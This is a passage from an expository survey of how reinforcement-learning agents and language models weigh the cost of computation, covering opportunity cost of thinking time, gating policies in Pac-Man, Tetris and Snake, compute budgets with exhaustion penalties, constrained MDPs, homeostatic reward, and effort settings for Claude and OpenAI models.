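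*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, 2011) models how animals switch between habit and planning. Habit gives a quick but uncertain estimate of what each action is worth. Planning takes time, but the model assumes it gives the true value. The agent plans only when the expected benefit of knowing the true value exceeds the planning time multiplied by a running average of recent reward. It can therefore estimate from its own rewards how much it loses by taking time to plan.

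*Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making* (2025) applies the same charge moment by moment. The task is to judge whether a display is moving left or right. If $V(s')$ is the value of the situation after watching for another $\delta t$ seconds, the value of continuing to watch is

$$\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s]-\rho\,\delta t.$$

The viewer uses those extra seconds to collect new evidence as well as to think about it. We can't separate the two using opportunity cost, because a second of looking forgoes as much reward as a second of computing.

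A fixed penalty of $\lambda=\rho\delta$ would produce the same behaviour as the clock if every computation took equally long, the agent earned nothing while computing, and its reward rate never changed. These conditions often fail. *Performance-gated deliberation* (Puelma Touzel, Cisek and Lajoie, 2022) addresses reward rates that vary with the surroundings. An animal that moves between rich and poor feeding grounds would think too long in the rich ones and too little in the poor ones if it always used its long-run average reward rate. The paper proposes estimating the rate over several timescales, so that the penalty can follow recent rewards.

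Sutlief, Walters and colleagues (2025) show in *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making* that the rate also depends on the agent's own policy. In the slower task above, an agent that thinks before every decision earns 1.33 points a second, and that is the full cost of a second of thought. The rate of an agent that never stops to think suggests a cost of only 1.2 points. In the paper's terms, 1.2 points of the full cost is opportunity cost and the remaining 0.13 is "apportionment" cost.

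Letting the world move on while the agent thinks could help in training. An agent that has just started learning earns little reward, so it loses little by taking time to think. By contrast, Orenstein and colleagues trained a Breakout agent with a fixed penalty for computation, which led it to cut back on decisions before it had learned to score.

In an untimed game of chess, thinking longer gives up nothing within the game, however much electricity the computer uses. Where delay does matter, its average effect can be misleading. A fifth of a second may not matter to a Pac-Man player in an empty corridor but may lose the game when a ghost is one square away. An agent can learn that difference only if, during training, the ghost keeps moving while the agent thinks.

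### From a fixed delay to a chosen one

*Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Ramstedt and Pal, 2019) gives every decision a delay of exactly one time step. While the agent computes its next action, the environment carries out the previous one. To predict what will happen, the agent needs to know which action is already under way, so the state becomes the pair $(s_t,a_t)$.

Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control, did worse with this delay than without it. The delay makes each action affect the reward one step later, so the algorithm needs two updates to learn what it otherwise learns in one. Ramstedt and Pal designed an algorithm for the delayed setting that outperformed Soft Actor-Critic with and without the delay. But the delay was the same however much an agent computed, so it gave agents no incentive to compute more or less.

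Muppidi and colleagues let the agent choose the delay. Their games advance at a fixed frame rate. At each frame, the game applies whatever action the agent has supplied, or a default such as "do nothing" if there is none. The game's rules and rewards stay as they were.

The agent has three parts:

- The *reflex policy* picks an action with a single pass through a neural network. This takes about two milliseconds, a small fraction of a frame.
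- The *search* is a tree search in the style of AlphaZero, guided by the same network. It finds better actions but takes $k$ frames, where $k$ is 1, 2, 3 or 4.
- The *gating policy* is a small network that chooses $k$.

Suppose the gating policy picks $k=4$ in Pac-Man. For three frames, the reflex policy steers in response to each new frame while the search runs in the background. On the fourth frame, the agent makes the move the search found, and the gating policy chooses again. The search first simulates the three reflex moves so that it plans for the position in which its own move will take effect. This requires a perfect simulator of the game, which the researchers list as a limitation.

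Choosing $k$ adds almost no delay, because one pass through the gating network is far quicker than a search. Muppidi and colleagues train the search network first, freeze it, and then train the gating policy on top with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. The value of a state in which the gating policy makes a choice is

$$V(s_t)=\mathbb{E}_{k\sim\pi_{\text{gate}}}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\gamma^{j}r_{t+j}+\gamma^{k}V(s_{t+k})\right].$$

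The first term is the reward that arrives during the $k$ frames, and the second is the discounted value of the state that follows. Compute DQN's training target had the same form, except that it also subtracted a charge $c$. Here, a longer search can lower the value only through its effects in the game, since the reflex moves may earn less than planned moves would have or leave the agent in a worse position. If a ghost catches Pac-Man on the second frame, the lost reward already lowers the value of choosing $k=4$.

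### Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake

Muppidi and colleagues compared the gating policy with agents that always search for the same number of frames, averaging over 100 episodes. (They also tested it on Hex and Go played against a clock, where the limit is on total thinking time.)

| Game | Best fixed search | Score of best fixed search | Score with gating policy | Gating policy in a separate test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
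| Pac-Man | 3 frames | 2149 | 2370 | 2246 |
| Tetris | 3 frames | 27.6 | 45.6 | 44.0 |
| Snake | 1 frame | 14.91 | 16.54 | 15.18 |

The gating policy won in all three games, but the last column is a reason for some caution. It gives the policy's score with every input intact, from an experiment in which the researchers blanked out the inputs one at a time. With those scores, the lead over the best fixed search falls from 10.3% to 4.5% in Pac-Man and from 10.9% to 1.8% in Snake. In Tetris it stays large, at 59% instead of 65%.

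The Tetris result has a different problem. To decide which search network to freeze, the researchers tested several with different fixed delays. The network they chose for Tetris scored 69.0 when it always searched for four frames, well above the gating policy's 45.6, even though the amount of search per frame was the same as in the main comparison. Something else must have differed between the two sets of runs, since no Snake score in the selection runs was above 2.5. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the size of the Tetris lead is uncertain.

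The gating policy generally chose longer searches in harder positions. In Tetris, it chose one-frame searches almost exclusively on near-empty boards, where most placements are fine. It chose two or four frames when the board was about a quarter to a third full and the stack was around 12 rows high. It never chose three frames, although that was the best fixed setting. In Snake, it mostly used one frame on open boards and turned to three when the snake's body left few safe routes. Just after the snake ate and grew, the share of three-frame searches rose from 3.2% to 13.5%.

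In Pac-Man, the gating policy searched for one frame when a ghost was close and for four when the ghosts were far away. (One of the paper's captions associates longer planning with higher threat in all three games, but the Pac-Man results show the reverse.) Danger makes a good decision more valuable, but it can also make delay more harmful, and near a ghost the harm from delay apparently matters more. An agent that received a fixed penalty per computation while the game stood still would not have this reason to hurry, and might well search longest when a ghost was close.

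### When to compute, but not how much

All of these agents use the same amount of computation. They run 32 simulations per frame, whatever the value of $k$, where a simulation is one trip down the search tree. Over four frames, an agent can pick $k=1$ four times and run four searches of 32 simulations, or pick $k=4$ once and run one search of 128, so the total is 128 either way. Muppidi and colleagues designed the comparison this way so that differences in score would reflect when the agent computes and not how much.

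The gating policy cannot skip the search, and its reward would give it little reason to do so. While the reflex policy steers, a search in the background delays nothing. A battery-powered robot trained in this way would go on searching at every frame until the battery was flat. (Training uses even more computation. For speed, the program works out what would happen with all four values of $k$ at every decision, then keeps one result and discards the rest.)

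The designer also still has some influence, because the choice to make 32 simulations take one frame determines how far the ghosts move per simulation. The number roughly matches what an H100, a fast graphics processor (GPU) for data centres, can run at nine frames a second. The designer of a video game can change the frame rate. For a robot catching a ball, gravity and the robot's own processor would determine how far the ball moves per simulation, so the case for leaving a penalty for computation out of the reward is stronger there.

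To check that the simulated delay was realistic, Muppidi and colleagues ran each game on one GPU and the search on another, without retraining. They tried three types of GPU (H100, A100 and A40) and five frame rates, from 8 to 12 frames a second. At nine frames a second, scores in all three games stayed close to those in simulation. The setup failed when searches could not finish in time. In Tetris at 12 frames a second, an H100 missed 0.014% of its deadlines, but a slower A40 missed 50.7%. Pac-Man was more sensitive, and an A100 missed 30.4% at the same frame rate.

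### Discounting as a hidden charge

Discounting penalizes an agent for taking time to think, even when the world doesn't change in the meantime. This happens in Hanna and Corrado's model of thinking actions, which they call a thought Markov decision process. The policy in this model depends on the world state $s$ and the agent's internal "thought state" $\tau$, which a thinking action changes to some $\tau'$.

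Let $v(s,\tau)$ be the agent's expected return under its current policy, starting from state $s$ and thought state $\tau$. Training switches the policy from acting to thinking only if $\gamma v(s,\tau')$ exceeds the value of the best immediate action. The new thought state $\tau'$ must therefore be worth more than $1/\gamma$ times the old one. With $\gamma=0.99$, a thinking action must raise the expected return by just over 1%, and the agent should stop thinking once the next one would raise it by less.

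In effect, discounting penalizes each thinking action by $(1-\gamma)\,v(s,\tau')$. If reward arrives at a steady rate of $\rho$ per step, the discounted return is $\rho/(1-\gamma)$, so the penalty equals $\rho$, the opportunity cost of spending one step thinking. Discounting is thus a reasonable way to account for time when rewards keep coming. It makes less sense when the only reward is for winning at the end of an untimed game, because a later win is worth just as much.

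Discounting each thought by $\gamma$ also assumes that a thought takes as long as a move. Hanna and Corrado suggest discounting a thought by $\gamma^{1/10}$ if it takes a tenth of the time. With $\gamma=0.99$, each thought then reduces the future return by about 0.1% instead of 1%.

When the agent expects a negative return, the implicit penalty that discounting places on thinking is also negative, so discounting can reward endless stalling. Stalling works only because the environment waits while the agent thinks. In a real-time game, a ghost chasing the agent would keep approaching during that time.

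In one of their experiments, thinking helped an agent even though the reward included no explicit penalty or bonus for it. The agent moved around a five-by-five grid and could also output symbols, which took a step but had no effect on the grid. In earlier training it had learned to go to the bottom right corner after symbol A and to the top left after symbol B. Its new task was to visit both corners in that order. It learned much faster than an identical agent that couldn't output symbols. The share of steps it used for symbols fell from about 30% to about 15%, or roughly two per episode. Once trained, the agent output A, walked to the first corner, output B and walked to the second.

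Hanna and Corrado also tested whether language models would benefit from thinking. They gave 11 models sums of five four-digit numbers, with and without the intermediate totals written out. All the models did better with the totals, and the accuracy of one with seven billion parameters rose from 5.1% to 96.1%. But the researchers supplied the totals, so the models had little left to do beyond the last addition. The test shows that correct thoughts help, but not whether the models would produce them unaided.

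### Thinking time in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network to play the game. A recurrent network carries its internal state from one step to the next, so an extra step gives it more computation even if the board hasn't changed. When they forced the trained agent to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, its performance on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5%.

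Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens inside such a network during the pause. They trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's internal state, where the agent would later walk and push each box. These predictions became more accurate over the 15 extra passes the network makes while the agent stands still for five steps. The agent seems to be improving a plan that it will then carry out. It began to benefit from pauses at about the same point in training as these internal plans appeared.

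Those pauses were forced on the agent, but Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a similar agent takes extra time without being forced to, even though it loses reward by doing so. Their agent could not stand still, and each step carried a penalty of 0.1 points, ten times the penalty that Guez and colleagues had used. Placing a box earned 1 point and finishing the level earned 10. The agent still sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box. The researchers counted 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most of them starting within the first five steps.

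Several results suggest that the agent uses these cycles to think rather than wandering aimlessly. The agent's internal plans were less accurate than usual when a cycle began, and they improved 60% faster per step during cycles than at other times. Forcing the agent to stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of steps standing still, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

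In another experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues separated the penalty for moving from the penalty for waiting by training new agents that could choose to stand still. The penalty for a move was still 0.1, while the penalty for a wait was between 0.05 and 0.1. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more the agents waited instead of walking in circles, and the total number of steps they used on the two stayed about the same. So the agents evidently didn't make most cycles for the sake of moving. However, some cycles were probably accidents, and the agents differed in skill, solving from about 60% to 70% of levels.

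Pacing can be well worth the penalty. Walking in a four-step circle loses the agent 0.4 points, so, ignoring discounting, it breaks even if it raises the chance of the 10-point finishing reward by four percentage points. In practice a smaller increase is enough, because an agent that gets stuck keeps losing points for each step until time runs out. An increase of four percentage points is realistic, since six forced pauses raised the success rate by 4.7%.

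The benefit of pausing appeared within the first 70 million steps of training, then slowly shrank on medium-difficulty levels but persisted on hard ones. This fits Hanna and Corrado's account, in which thinking stops being worthwhile once the agent chooses well enough without it.

The step penalty in Sokoban applies to time rather than computation, since the network does the same amount of work at every step. An agent that could run its network a few more times before moving would get the same thinking time without any extra penalty.

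## The case for a limited budget with a penalty for running out

The argument for a compute budget is that the cost of computation should depend on how much of the budget remains. A robot with a full battery has enough charge to plan a long route. At 3%, the same planning would use just as much energy, but the robot may need all its remaining charge to reach the charger. A fixed compute price would be the same in both cases. So would the opportunity cost of time, which depends on how fast the agent earns reward and not on how much charge it has left. Animals living off their fat and chess players on a clock face the same problem as the robot.

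The designer adds the remaining budget $b$ to the state, so the agent sees the pair $(s,b)$. A thinking action that uses $n$ units reduces $b$ to $b-n$. If the budget reaches zero, the agent receives an exhaustion penalty, a negative reward of size $P$. The designer chooses $P$ and the starting budget, but does not set a separate penalty for each computation.

### What one unit is worth

A price emerges anyway. Let $V(s,b)$ be the highest expected return from state $s$ with $b$ units left. The shadow price of a unit is

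$$V(s,b)-V(s,b-1),$$

the return that the agent loses by having one unit fewer. It should use a unit now only if that improves the present decision by more than the shadow price.

Suppose that three decisions in ten are hard, the rest are easy, and $P$ is zero for now. A unit of thought adds 1 point to a hard decision and 0.1 to an easy one, and no decision can use more than one unit. A unit saved for the last decision is therefore worth $0.3\times1+0.7\times0.1=0.37$ points on average. If the agent has two decisions to go and one unit left, it should use the unit now only if the current decision is hard, because an easy one would gain less than the 0.37 it gives up.

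The same reasoning applies to earlier decisions. A single unit is worth 0.56 with two decisions left, 0.69 with three and 0.97 with ten, because the agent is more likely to meet a hard decision when more remain. If it has as many units as decisions, it can think about every decision, so a spare unit is worth nothing.

No constant penalty per unit of computation does as well as the best policy. With two decisions and one unit, a penalty between 0.1 and 1 makes the agent think only about hard decisions, for an average gain of 0.51. The best policy gains 0.56 because it also uses a leftover unit on an easy last decision. With a penalty below 0.1, the agent uses the unit on the first decision, whether it is easy or hard, and gains 0.37.

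A budget makes the agent ration its computation within an episode, but it gives the agent no reason to finish with units left over. Unused units are worth nothing at the end, so an agent with a hundred units and a hundred easy decisions will use all hundred units to gain 10 points. Only a penalty for each unit used would give it a reason to save some.

An exhaustion penalty changes this for the last unit. At $P=0.5$, using that unit on a hard decision nets 0.5 points and using it on an easy one loses 0.4, so the agent keeps it for hard decisions. Above $P=1$ it never uses the unit at all, and an agent that starts with ten units behaves as if it had nine. A penalty of 2 and a penalty of 2,000 then have the same effect. (If the designer penalises only overdrawing the budget, and not reaching zero, the agent can use the last unit freely.)

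### Side effects of the penalty

The energy a computation will use is rarely known in advance. A computation that would improve the last decision by $g$ but has a chance $q$ of exhausting the budget is worth running only if $g>qP$. Suppose a search gains 1 point and is equally likely to use any whole number of units from one to ten. With a penalty of $P=2$, the agent needs at least seven units left before it will start. At $P=4$ it needs nine, and above $P=10$ it needs eleven, so that it cannot run out. A large penalty makes the agent keep a safety margin, most of which may be unused when the episode ends.

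An agent that can't see its budget faces the same inequality. Any computation might empty the battery, so if the penalty is large, the agent should hold back on computation even when the battery is full.

Discounting, however, weakens a distant penalty. At $\gamma=0.99$, a penalty of 10 that is 300 steps away counts as about 0.49, so the agent will choose a computation that gains half a point now even if it is certain to exhaust the budget 300 steps later. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 increases the discounted penalty to 7.4. But a battery that lasts an hour at ten decisions a second runs out after 36,000 steps, and over that many steps even the higher discount factor reduces the penalty to almost zero.

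The penalty can also backfire when exhaustion is unavoidable, for example because the battery drains even while the processor idles. If an agent earns 0.1 points a step and has 20 steps of charge left, it can expect 2 points followed by a penalty of, say, 5. It does best to end the episode at once, if it can. If it can't, discounting makes delay valuable. Postponing a penalty of 10 from step 50 to step 51 is worth 0.06 points, so the agent will skip a computation that gains 0.05 if the saving keeps it running for one more step. The designer gets a worse decision and a battery that goes flat anyway. (Without discounting, a penalty that is certain to arrive is a constant and changes nothing.)

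### Penalty, termination or a weaker policy

A designer can also end the episode when the budget runs out. There is then no need to choose $P$, because the agent loses whatever it would still have earned, which is a lot at the start and almost nothing near the end. This works badly if the remaining rewards are negative. In Sokoban, where each step loses points, a stuck agent with a limited budget would score higher by using it up on purpose.

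Termination also makes experiments harder to interpret. *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (2025) describes simulated foragers that use more energy if they have larger neural networks. The researchers kept them alive when their energy reached zero, because in an earlier study running out of energy had shortened agents' lives, which gave those without energy costs more time to score.

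The third possibility is that an agent with no budget left falls back on a policy that needs hardly any computation. It loses only the benefit of further thinking, as in the two-decision example with $P=0$. Some language-model systems do something similar. The one in *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), for example, submits its latest output when the budget runs out. A fallback suits a chess program, which can always move instantly, better than it suits a drone.

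Muppidi and colleagues tried both termination and fallback, in Hex on an 11×11 board and Go on a 9×9 board. The board doesn't change while a player thinks, but each player has a clock that loses one tick for every simulation in the tree search, so the clock is a compute budget. Before each move, the gating policy uses the position and the time left to choose the number of simulations: 2, 8, 32 or 128 in Hex, and 16, 32, 64 or 96 in Go. When the clock runs out, the reflex policy plays the rest of the game.

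The researchers tested clocks of 300, 1200, 2300, 3500 and 4100 ticks and averaged the results. A score of 0.5 means an even record against the other players.

| Game | Gating policy | Best fixed search | Best hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed Hex | 0.58 | 0.43 (128 simulations) | 0.46 (always use the maximum) |
| Speed Go | 0.59 | 0.51 (64 simulations) | 0.50 (search most in mid-game) |

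In Hex, "always use the maximum" scored 0.46 and a fixed search of 128 scored 0.43, although they appear to be the same strategy. Unless they differ in some way that the paper leaves out, this gap of 0.03 roughly indicates the noise. The gating policy's leads over the best alternatives, 0.12 and 0.08, are well above that.

The budgets were too small for a player to run the largest search on every move of a long game. A Hex player makes at most 61 moves, and 4100 ticks cover only 32 searches of the largest size, while 300 ticks cover two. In Go, 300 ticks cover only 18 searches of even the smallest size. In a game where it makes more than 18 moves, the player therefore runs out whatever it does and can choose only which moves to search on, so a penalty for running out would be pointless.

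The gating policy mostly picked the smallest search when it had 300 ticks and spread its choices much more evenly when it had 4100. We would expect this from the shadow price, since a tick is worth more when fewer are available. The researchers trained one policy on many clocks, so it learned to respond to the time remaining instead of memorising a schedule for one budget.

Muppidi and colleagues had first considered the usual chess rule, under which a player who runs out of time loses. In a separate test of Hex with that rule, the gating policy averaged 0.69 against its strongest fixed-search opponent, which always used 32 simulations, and 0.89 against the one that always used 128. The opponents were losing on time, so the gating policy could win by managing its clock carefully, even if it didn't spend its searches on the right positions. Its advantage over the opponents that searched most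 disappeared only on the longest clocks, where it scored about 0.49 against them, presumably because they could then finish their games. The researchers switched to the fallback because the timeout rule had made the problem too easy. The rule acted as a very large exhaustion penalty and mostly taught the agent to keep a safety margin.

### How a budget sets a price

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning have studied budgets for decades, usually budgets for damage or risk and not for computation. Their standard model is the constrained Markov decision process. It asks for the policy with the highest expected return $\mathbb{E}[R]$ among those whose expected total cost $\mathbb{E}[C]$ is at most $B$. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ turns the limit into part of the objective:

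$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\left(\mathbb{E}[C]-B\right).$$

For any given $\lambda$, the term $\lambda B$ is a constant. The agent is then simply maximising its reward minus a price of $\lambda$ per unit of cost, so if $C$ counts computations, $\lambda$ is a compute price. Harb and colleagues had interpreted their deliberation cost in this way but set it by hand. A program can instead find it during training, by repeatedly replacing $\lambda$ with

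$$\max\left(0,\;\lambda+\eta\left(\mathbb{E}[C]-B\right)\right),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The price rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under.

This would determine what to charge for computation, provided the designer knows the budget, but it doesn't always settle on one policy. In the example with hard and easy decisions, a budget of half a unit per decision is enough for all the hard ones and two-sevenths of the easy ones. If the charge is above 0.1, the agent thinks only about hard decisions and uses 0.3 units on average. If it is below 0.1, the agent thinks about every decision and uses a whole unit. At exactly 0.1, the agent is indifferent to thinking about easy decisions, and has to choose at random which ones to think about to meet the budget. A learning program may keep switching between thinking only about hard decisions and thinking about all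 of them.

A more serious limitation is that the constraint applies to an average. An agent limited to an average of ten units per episode could use none in half its episodes and twenty in the rest, which would be impossible with a battery that holds ten. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020) gives a small example in which the right action in one state depends on how much budget is left, so a policy based only on the state cannot always choose correctly.

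In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) dealt with this by adding the remaining budget to the state. In their ideal version, exceeding the budget carries an infinite penalty. A computer can't learn from infinite numbers, so they use a finite penalty $n$, which applies at every step after the budget has gone below zero. They prove that an optimal policy needs to know only the state and the remaining budget, and that as $n$ grows, the optimal values approach those of the ideal version. Their method changes only the environment, so it works with many existing learning algorithms. They can also train a single policy for different budgets by varying the budget at the start of each training episode, as Muppidi and colleagues did with clocks.

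Their general formulation discounts costs, which would be a mistake for a battery. Dividing the remaining budget by a discount factor of 0.99 at each step would turn 100 unused units into about 101 after one step. For a physical supply like a battery's charge, that factor should be 1, even if the agent discounts its rewards.

Two other designs avoid the penalty. The policy in *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (2019) takes a budget as an input and chooses both an action and the budget for the next step. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses the remaining budget to rule out actions that would use too much of it, though this leaves no permitted action in some states. This should rarely be a problem when the budget is for computation, because an agent can nearly always act without further thought.

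There is also a middle way between a fixed price and a sudden penalty. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, study tasks that never end, with a limit on average cost. A multiplier that keeps changing also keeps changing the reward, which makes it hard to prove that learning goes well. They therefore fix the reward and add to the state a running total $z$ of how far the agent has overspent. A step that moves the total from $z$ to $z'$ earns

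$$r+\Phi(z)-\Phi(z'),\qquad \Phi(z)=\begin{cases}0 & z\le 0\\ \Lambda z^2/(2W) & 0<z\le W\\ \Lambda\,(z-W/2) & z>W.\end{cases}$$

The slope of $\Phi$ is the extra penalty for overspending by one more unit. It is zero while the agent is within its allowance, rises steadily as the overspending approaches $W$, and stays at $\Lambda$ after that. For problems with a finite number of states, Yu and colleagues prove that after $T$ steps both the lost reward and the total overspending grow roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, so the average overspending per step shrinks towards zero. That guarantee would suit an electricity bill but not a battery, which can't supply more energy than it holds.

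### A robot that sees its budget

*When Should a Robot Think?* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2026) trains a small policy to decide when a simulated household robot should consult a language model. At each step the policy either acts directly or requests a plan, with or without a second call to check it. Its inputs are the current observation, a short history of what has worked and the fraction of its budget that remains.

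In one experiment the researchers hid the remaining budget from the policy. The success rate fell from 87.6% to 80.9%, and the average number of calls to the language model rose from 11.3 to 15.8. In another, they cut the remaining budget by a fixed fraction at a random moment:

| Policy | Success before cut | Success after cut | Calls before cut | Calls after cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | 87.6% | 74.9% | 11.3 | 7.6 |
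| Hand-written rule | 78.5% | 61.8% | 14.2 | 15.1 |

The trained policy reduced calls to the model by a third, while the rule of calling it whenever an uncertainty signal is high increased them slightly.

These results support showing an agent its budget, but they provide little evidence about penalties for running out, because the reward doesn't include one. It does include a penalty for delay, which Liu and colleagues describe in two ways. In one place it covers the time taken by every action, including physical ones, and in another it covers only reasoning. The budget in the simplified tasks also can't have been a firm limit for every agent. Each episode had a budget of 50 to 100 units and each call used 5 to 20, but an agent that called the model at every step made 50 calls, which would use at least 250 units.

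The researchers did enforce a token limit when they moved the policy to ALFRED, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. They compared it with an agent trained with the same average budget and a Lagrange multiplier, updated by the rule above. On navigation tasks, their policy succeeded 82.7% of the time with 980 tokens per episode, against 79.3% with 1,950 tokens for the multiplier agent. Consulting the model at every step raised success to 84.0% but used 4,100 tokens. The paper doesn't state whether the multiplier agent could also see its budget, so the policy's lead over that agent can't be confidently credited to the visible budget.

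### Hunger and gambling

Animals manage finite stocks without any designer to set a penalty, and biologists have two well-known theories of how they do it. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward by the body's needs. Each need, such as blood sugar or temperature, has an ideal level called the setpoint. The animal's "drive" $D$ measures how far its body is from the setpoints, and the reward for any event is the amount by which it reduces the drive. For a single need with level $h$ and setpoint $h^*$,

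$$D(h)=|h^*-h|^{n/m},\qquad r_t=D(h_t)-D(h_{t+1}),$$

with $n>m>1$. Take an exponent of 2 and a setpoint of 10 units of energy. Dropping from 9 units to 8 raises the drive from 1 to 4, for a reward of −3. Dropping from 2 to 1 raises it from 64 to 81, for a reward of −17. Keramati and Gutkin did not model computation, but if thinking used that energy, each thought would cost more as the stock ran down, with no sudden penalty at zero.

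They prove that an animal maximising its discounted reward also minimises its discounted deviation from the setpoint. The discounting is essential because, without it, the rewards along any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. A path that nearly kills the animal would then earn the same total reward as a safe path with the same starting and ending drive.

A gradual cost has an advantage in training because an agent learns about an exhaustion penalty only by running out, which a real robot can't do very often. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent started with no prior knowledge, 30 units from its setpoint, and in a million trials never went further than 40 units away. Each step away from the setpoint brought a small punishment, so the agent learned to turn back long before it reached a dangerous level.

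The second theory, the energy-budget rule, concerns a bird that needs a certain amount of food by nightfall to survive until morning. If its expected intake is enough, it should choose a reliable source of food. If not, it should gamble. For example, a bird that needs 10 seeds might choose between a patch that always gives 8 and one that gives 4 or 12 with equal likelihood. Both average 8, but the bird is certain to die if it chooses the first and has an even chance of surviving if it chooses the second.

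Under homeostatic learning, the bird should do the opposite. With a setpoint of 20 seeds and an exponent of 2, the reliable patch leaves a drive of 144 and the variable one an average drive of 160, so the bird takes the reliable 8 seeds and starves. The theories differ because homeostatic learning uses a smooth curve instead of a threshold, and a designer must also choose between the two. An exhaustion penalty is a threshold, so an agent with ten units left and a problem to finish should prefer a search that takes 4 or 20 units at random to one that always takes 12, because only the first can finish within the budget.

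The evidence from real animals is mixed. As *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* recounts, the rule grew out of a 1980 experiment by Caraco and colleagues, in which yellow-eyed juncos avoided variable feeders when well supplied with energy and preferred them when short of it. David Stephens formalised the rule soon afterwards. A later revision adds that an animal should be indifferent to risk when its prospects are very good or very bad, because the choice then makes little difference to its survival. But *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings* reports that a large body of experiments gives the rule only weak support. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats avoided risk when food was plentiful, but became indifferent to it rather than preferring it when food was scarce. In *Motivational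 State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, hungry or thirsty mice avoided risk more than sated ones did, the opposite of what the rule predicts.

### Simulated agents that can starve

Several recent simulations include agents that die when their energy reaches zero, but in most of them thinking uses no energy. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language-model agents on a grid with patches of food. Moving took 2 units of energy, staying put took 1 and reproducing took 150, but reasoning took none, however long it was. The simulated cells in *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) use energy for metabolism, movement, reproduction and combat.

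*Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) comes a little closer. Its foragers die when their food or water reserves reach zero, and they have a limited capacity for sensing their own needs. Agents that sensed their most urgent need more precisely survived 41% of trials, compared with 20% for agents that divided the same capacity equally. But this capacity limits only observation, and it renews at every step. The reserves fall by one unit per step however much the agent plans.

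In other simulations, a brain consumes energy whether or not the agent uses it. In *Big Brains and Changing Environments* (2026), a forager with a larger neural network uses more energy per step. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026) describes simulated insects that lose 0.0025 units of energy per step just by living, up to 0.0008 by moving and 0.0001 by having a brain of the initial size. Evolution may favour smaller brains under these conditions, but an individual can't save energy by thinking less about an easy decision.

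In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), thinking does reduce a model's stock of energy. Five language models, each with roughly four to nine billion parameters, earn energy by answering multiple-choice questions. Every token they write, including reasoning tokens, uses energy in proportion to the square root of the model's size. A model that runs out of energy shuts down unless another model donates some. Each run lasts up to 30 rounds.

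When each model's goal was to maximise its own energy, the three smallest survived all 30 rounds in every run. The two largest always shut down, after 14 and 5 rounds on average. Hansen and colleagues then made each token use the same amount of energy for every model, and none shut down. This was partly because the change reduced the energy used per token for all five models, by half for the smallest and by two-thirds for the largest.

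That change also allows a rough test of whether the models economised. Dividing the energy they used by the energy deducted per token gives the number of tokens they wrote. The largest model wrote about 10,000 tokens per round at the high rate and about 10,200 at the low one, and for the other four the difference was at most about 5%. The comparison is less clear when the goal was to maximise the group's energy, because models also gave energy away. Each model had instructions stating how much energy a token used and that it would shut down at zero, and it could see the results of its last ten rounds. Yet a threefold difference in the rate hardly changed how much the largest model wrote, even though it ran out of energy every time at the high rate. Hansen and colleagues did not train the models on the outcome, so the models had no reward signal from which to learn to write less.

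## The case for keeping the cost of computation out of the reward

The agents in the last three sections learned when or how much to compute. Many designers would rather leave that choice to whoever runs the finished agent, and reward the agent only for the quality of its decisions. The operator knows what a good answer is worth and what computing costs at the time. A penalty for computation is fixed during training, so if the price of computing halves, the designer may have to retrain the agent, whereas the operator can change a setting in seconds.

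### Setting the amount by hand

Game programs have long left the cost of computation out of the reward and used a separate rule to set thinking time. This suits tree search because the same trained network can guide a search of any length. AlphaZero used a twentieth of its remaining time on each move, so it never quite ran out. On a three-hour clock, that rule allows nine minutes for the first move, about three and a half for the twentieth and just over one for the fortieth. But the rule depends only on the clock, so an obvious recapture gets as much time as a difficult sacrifice at the same point in the game.

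Language models now come with a similar control. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced a setting called "effort" in late 2025. By default, the model used as many tokens as it needed for the best result. Users could lower the setting to get faster, less expensive responses, with "some reduction in capability". The current version, described in Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, has five levels from low to max, and the default on two recent models is medium. OpenAI lists seven levels, from none to max, though each of its models supports only some of them. OpenAI recommends the second-highest level only when a customer's own tests show a benefit that justifies the extra time and expense.

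These settings leave the model to decide part of how much it thinks. At every level, Claude thinks more about some requests than others, and Anthropic describes effort as "soft guidance" that doesn't guarantee a number of tokens. Customers can also set a hard limit on the combined length of the thinking and the answer. OpenAI warns that a model may reach such a limit before it has written any visible answer, and the customer still pays for the tokens.

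Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* advises users to set effort as a general preference, not task by task. The model must then distinguish easy tasks from hard ones itself, an ability it had to learn in training. Users can't tell from the settings whether that training included a penalty on tokens.

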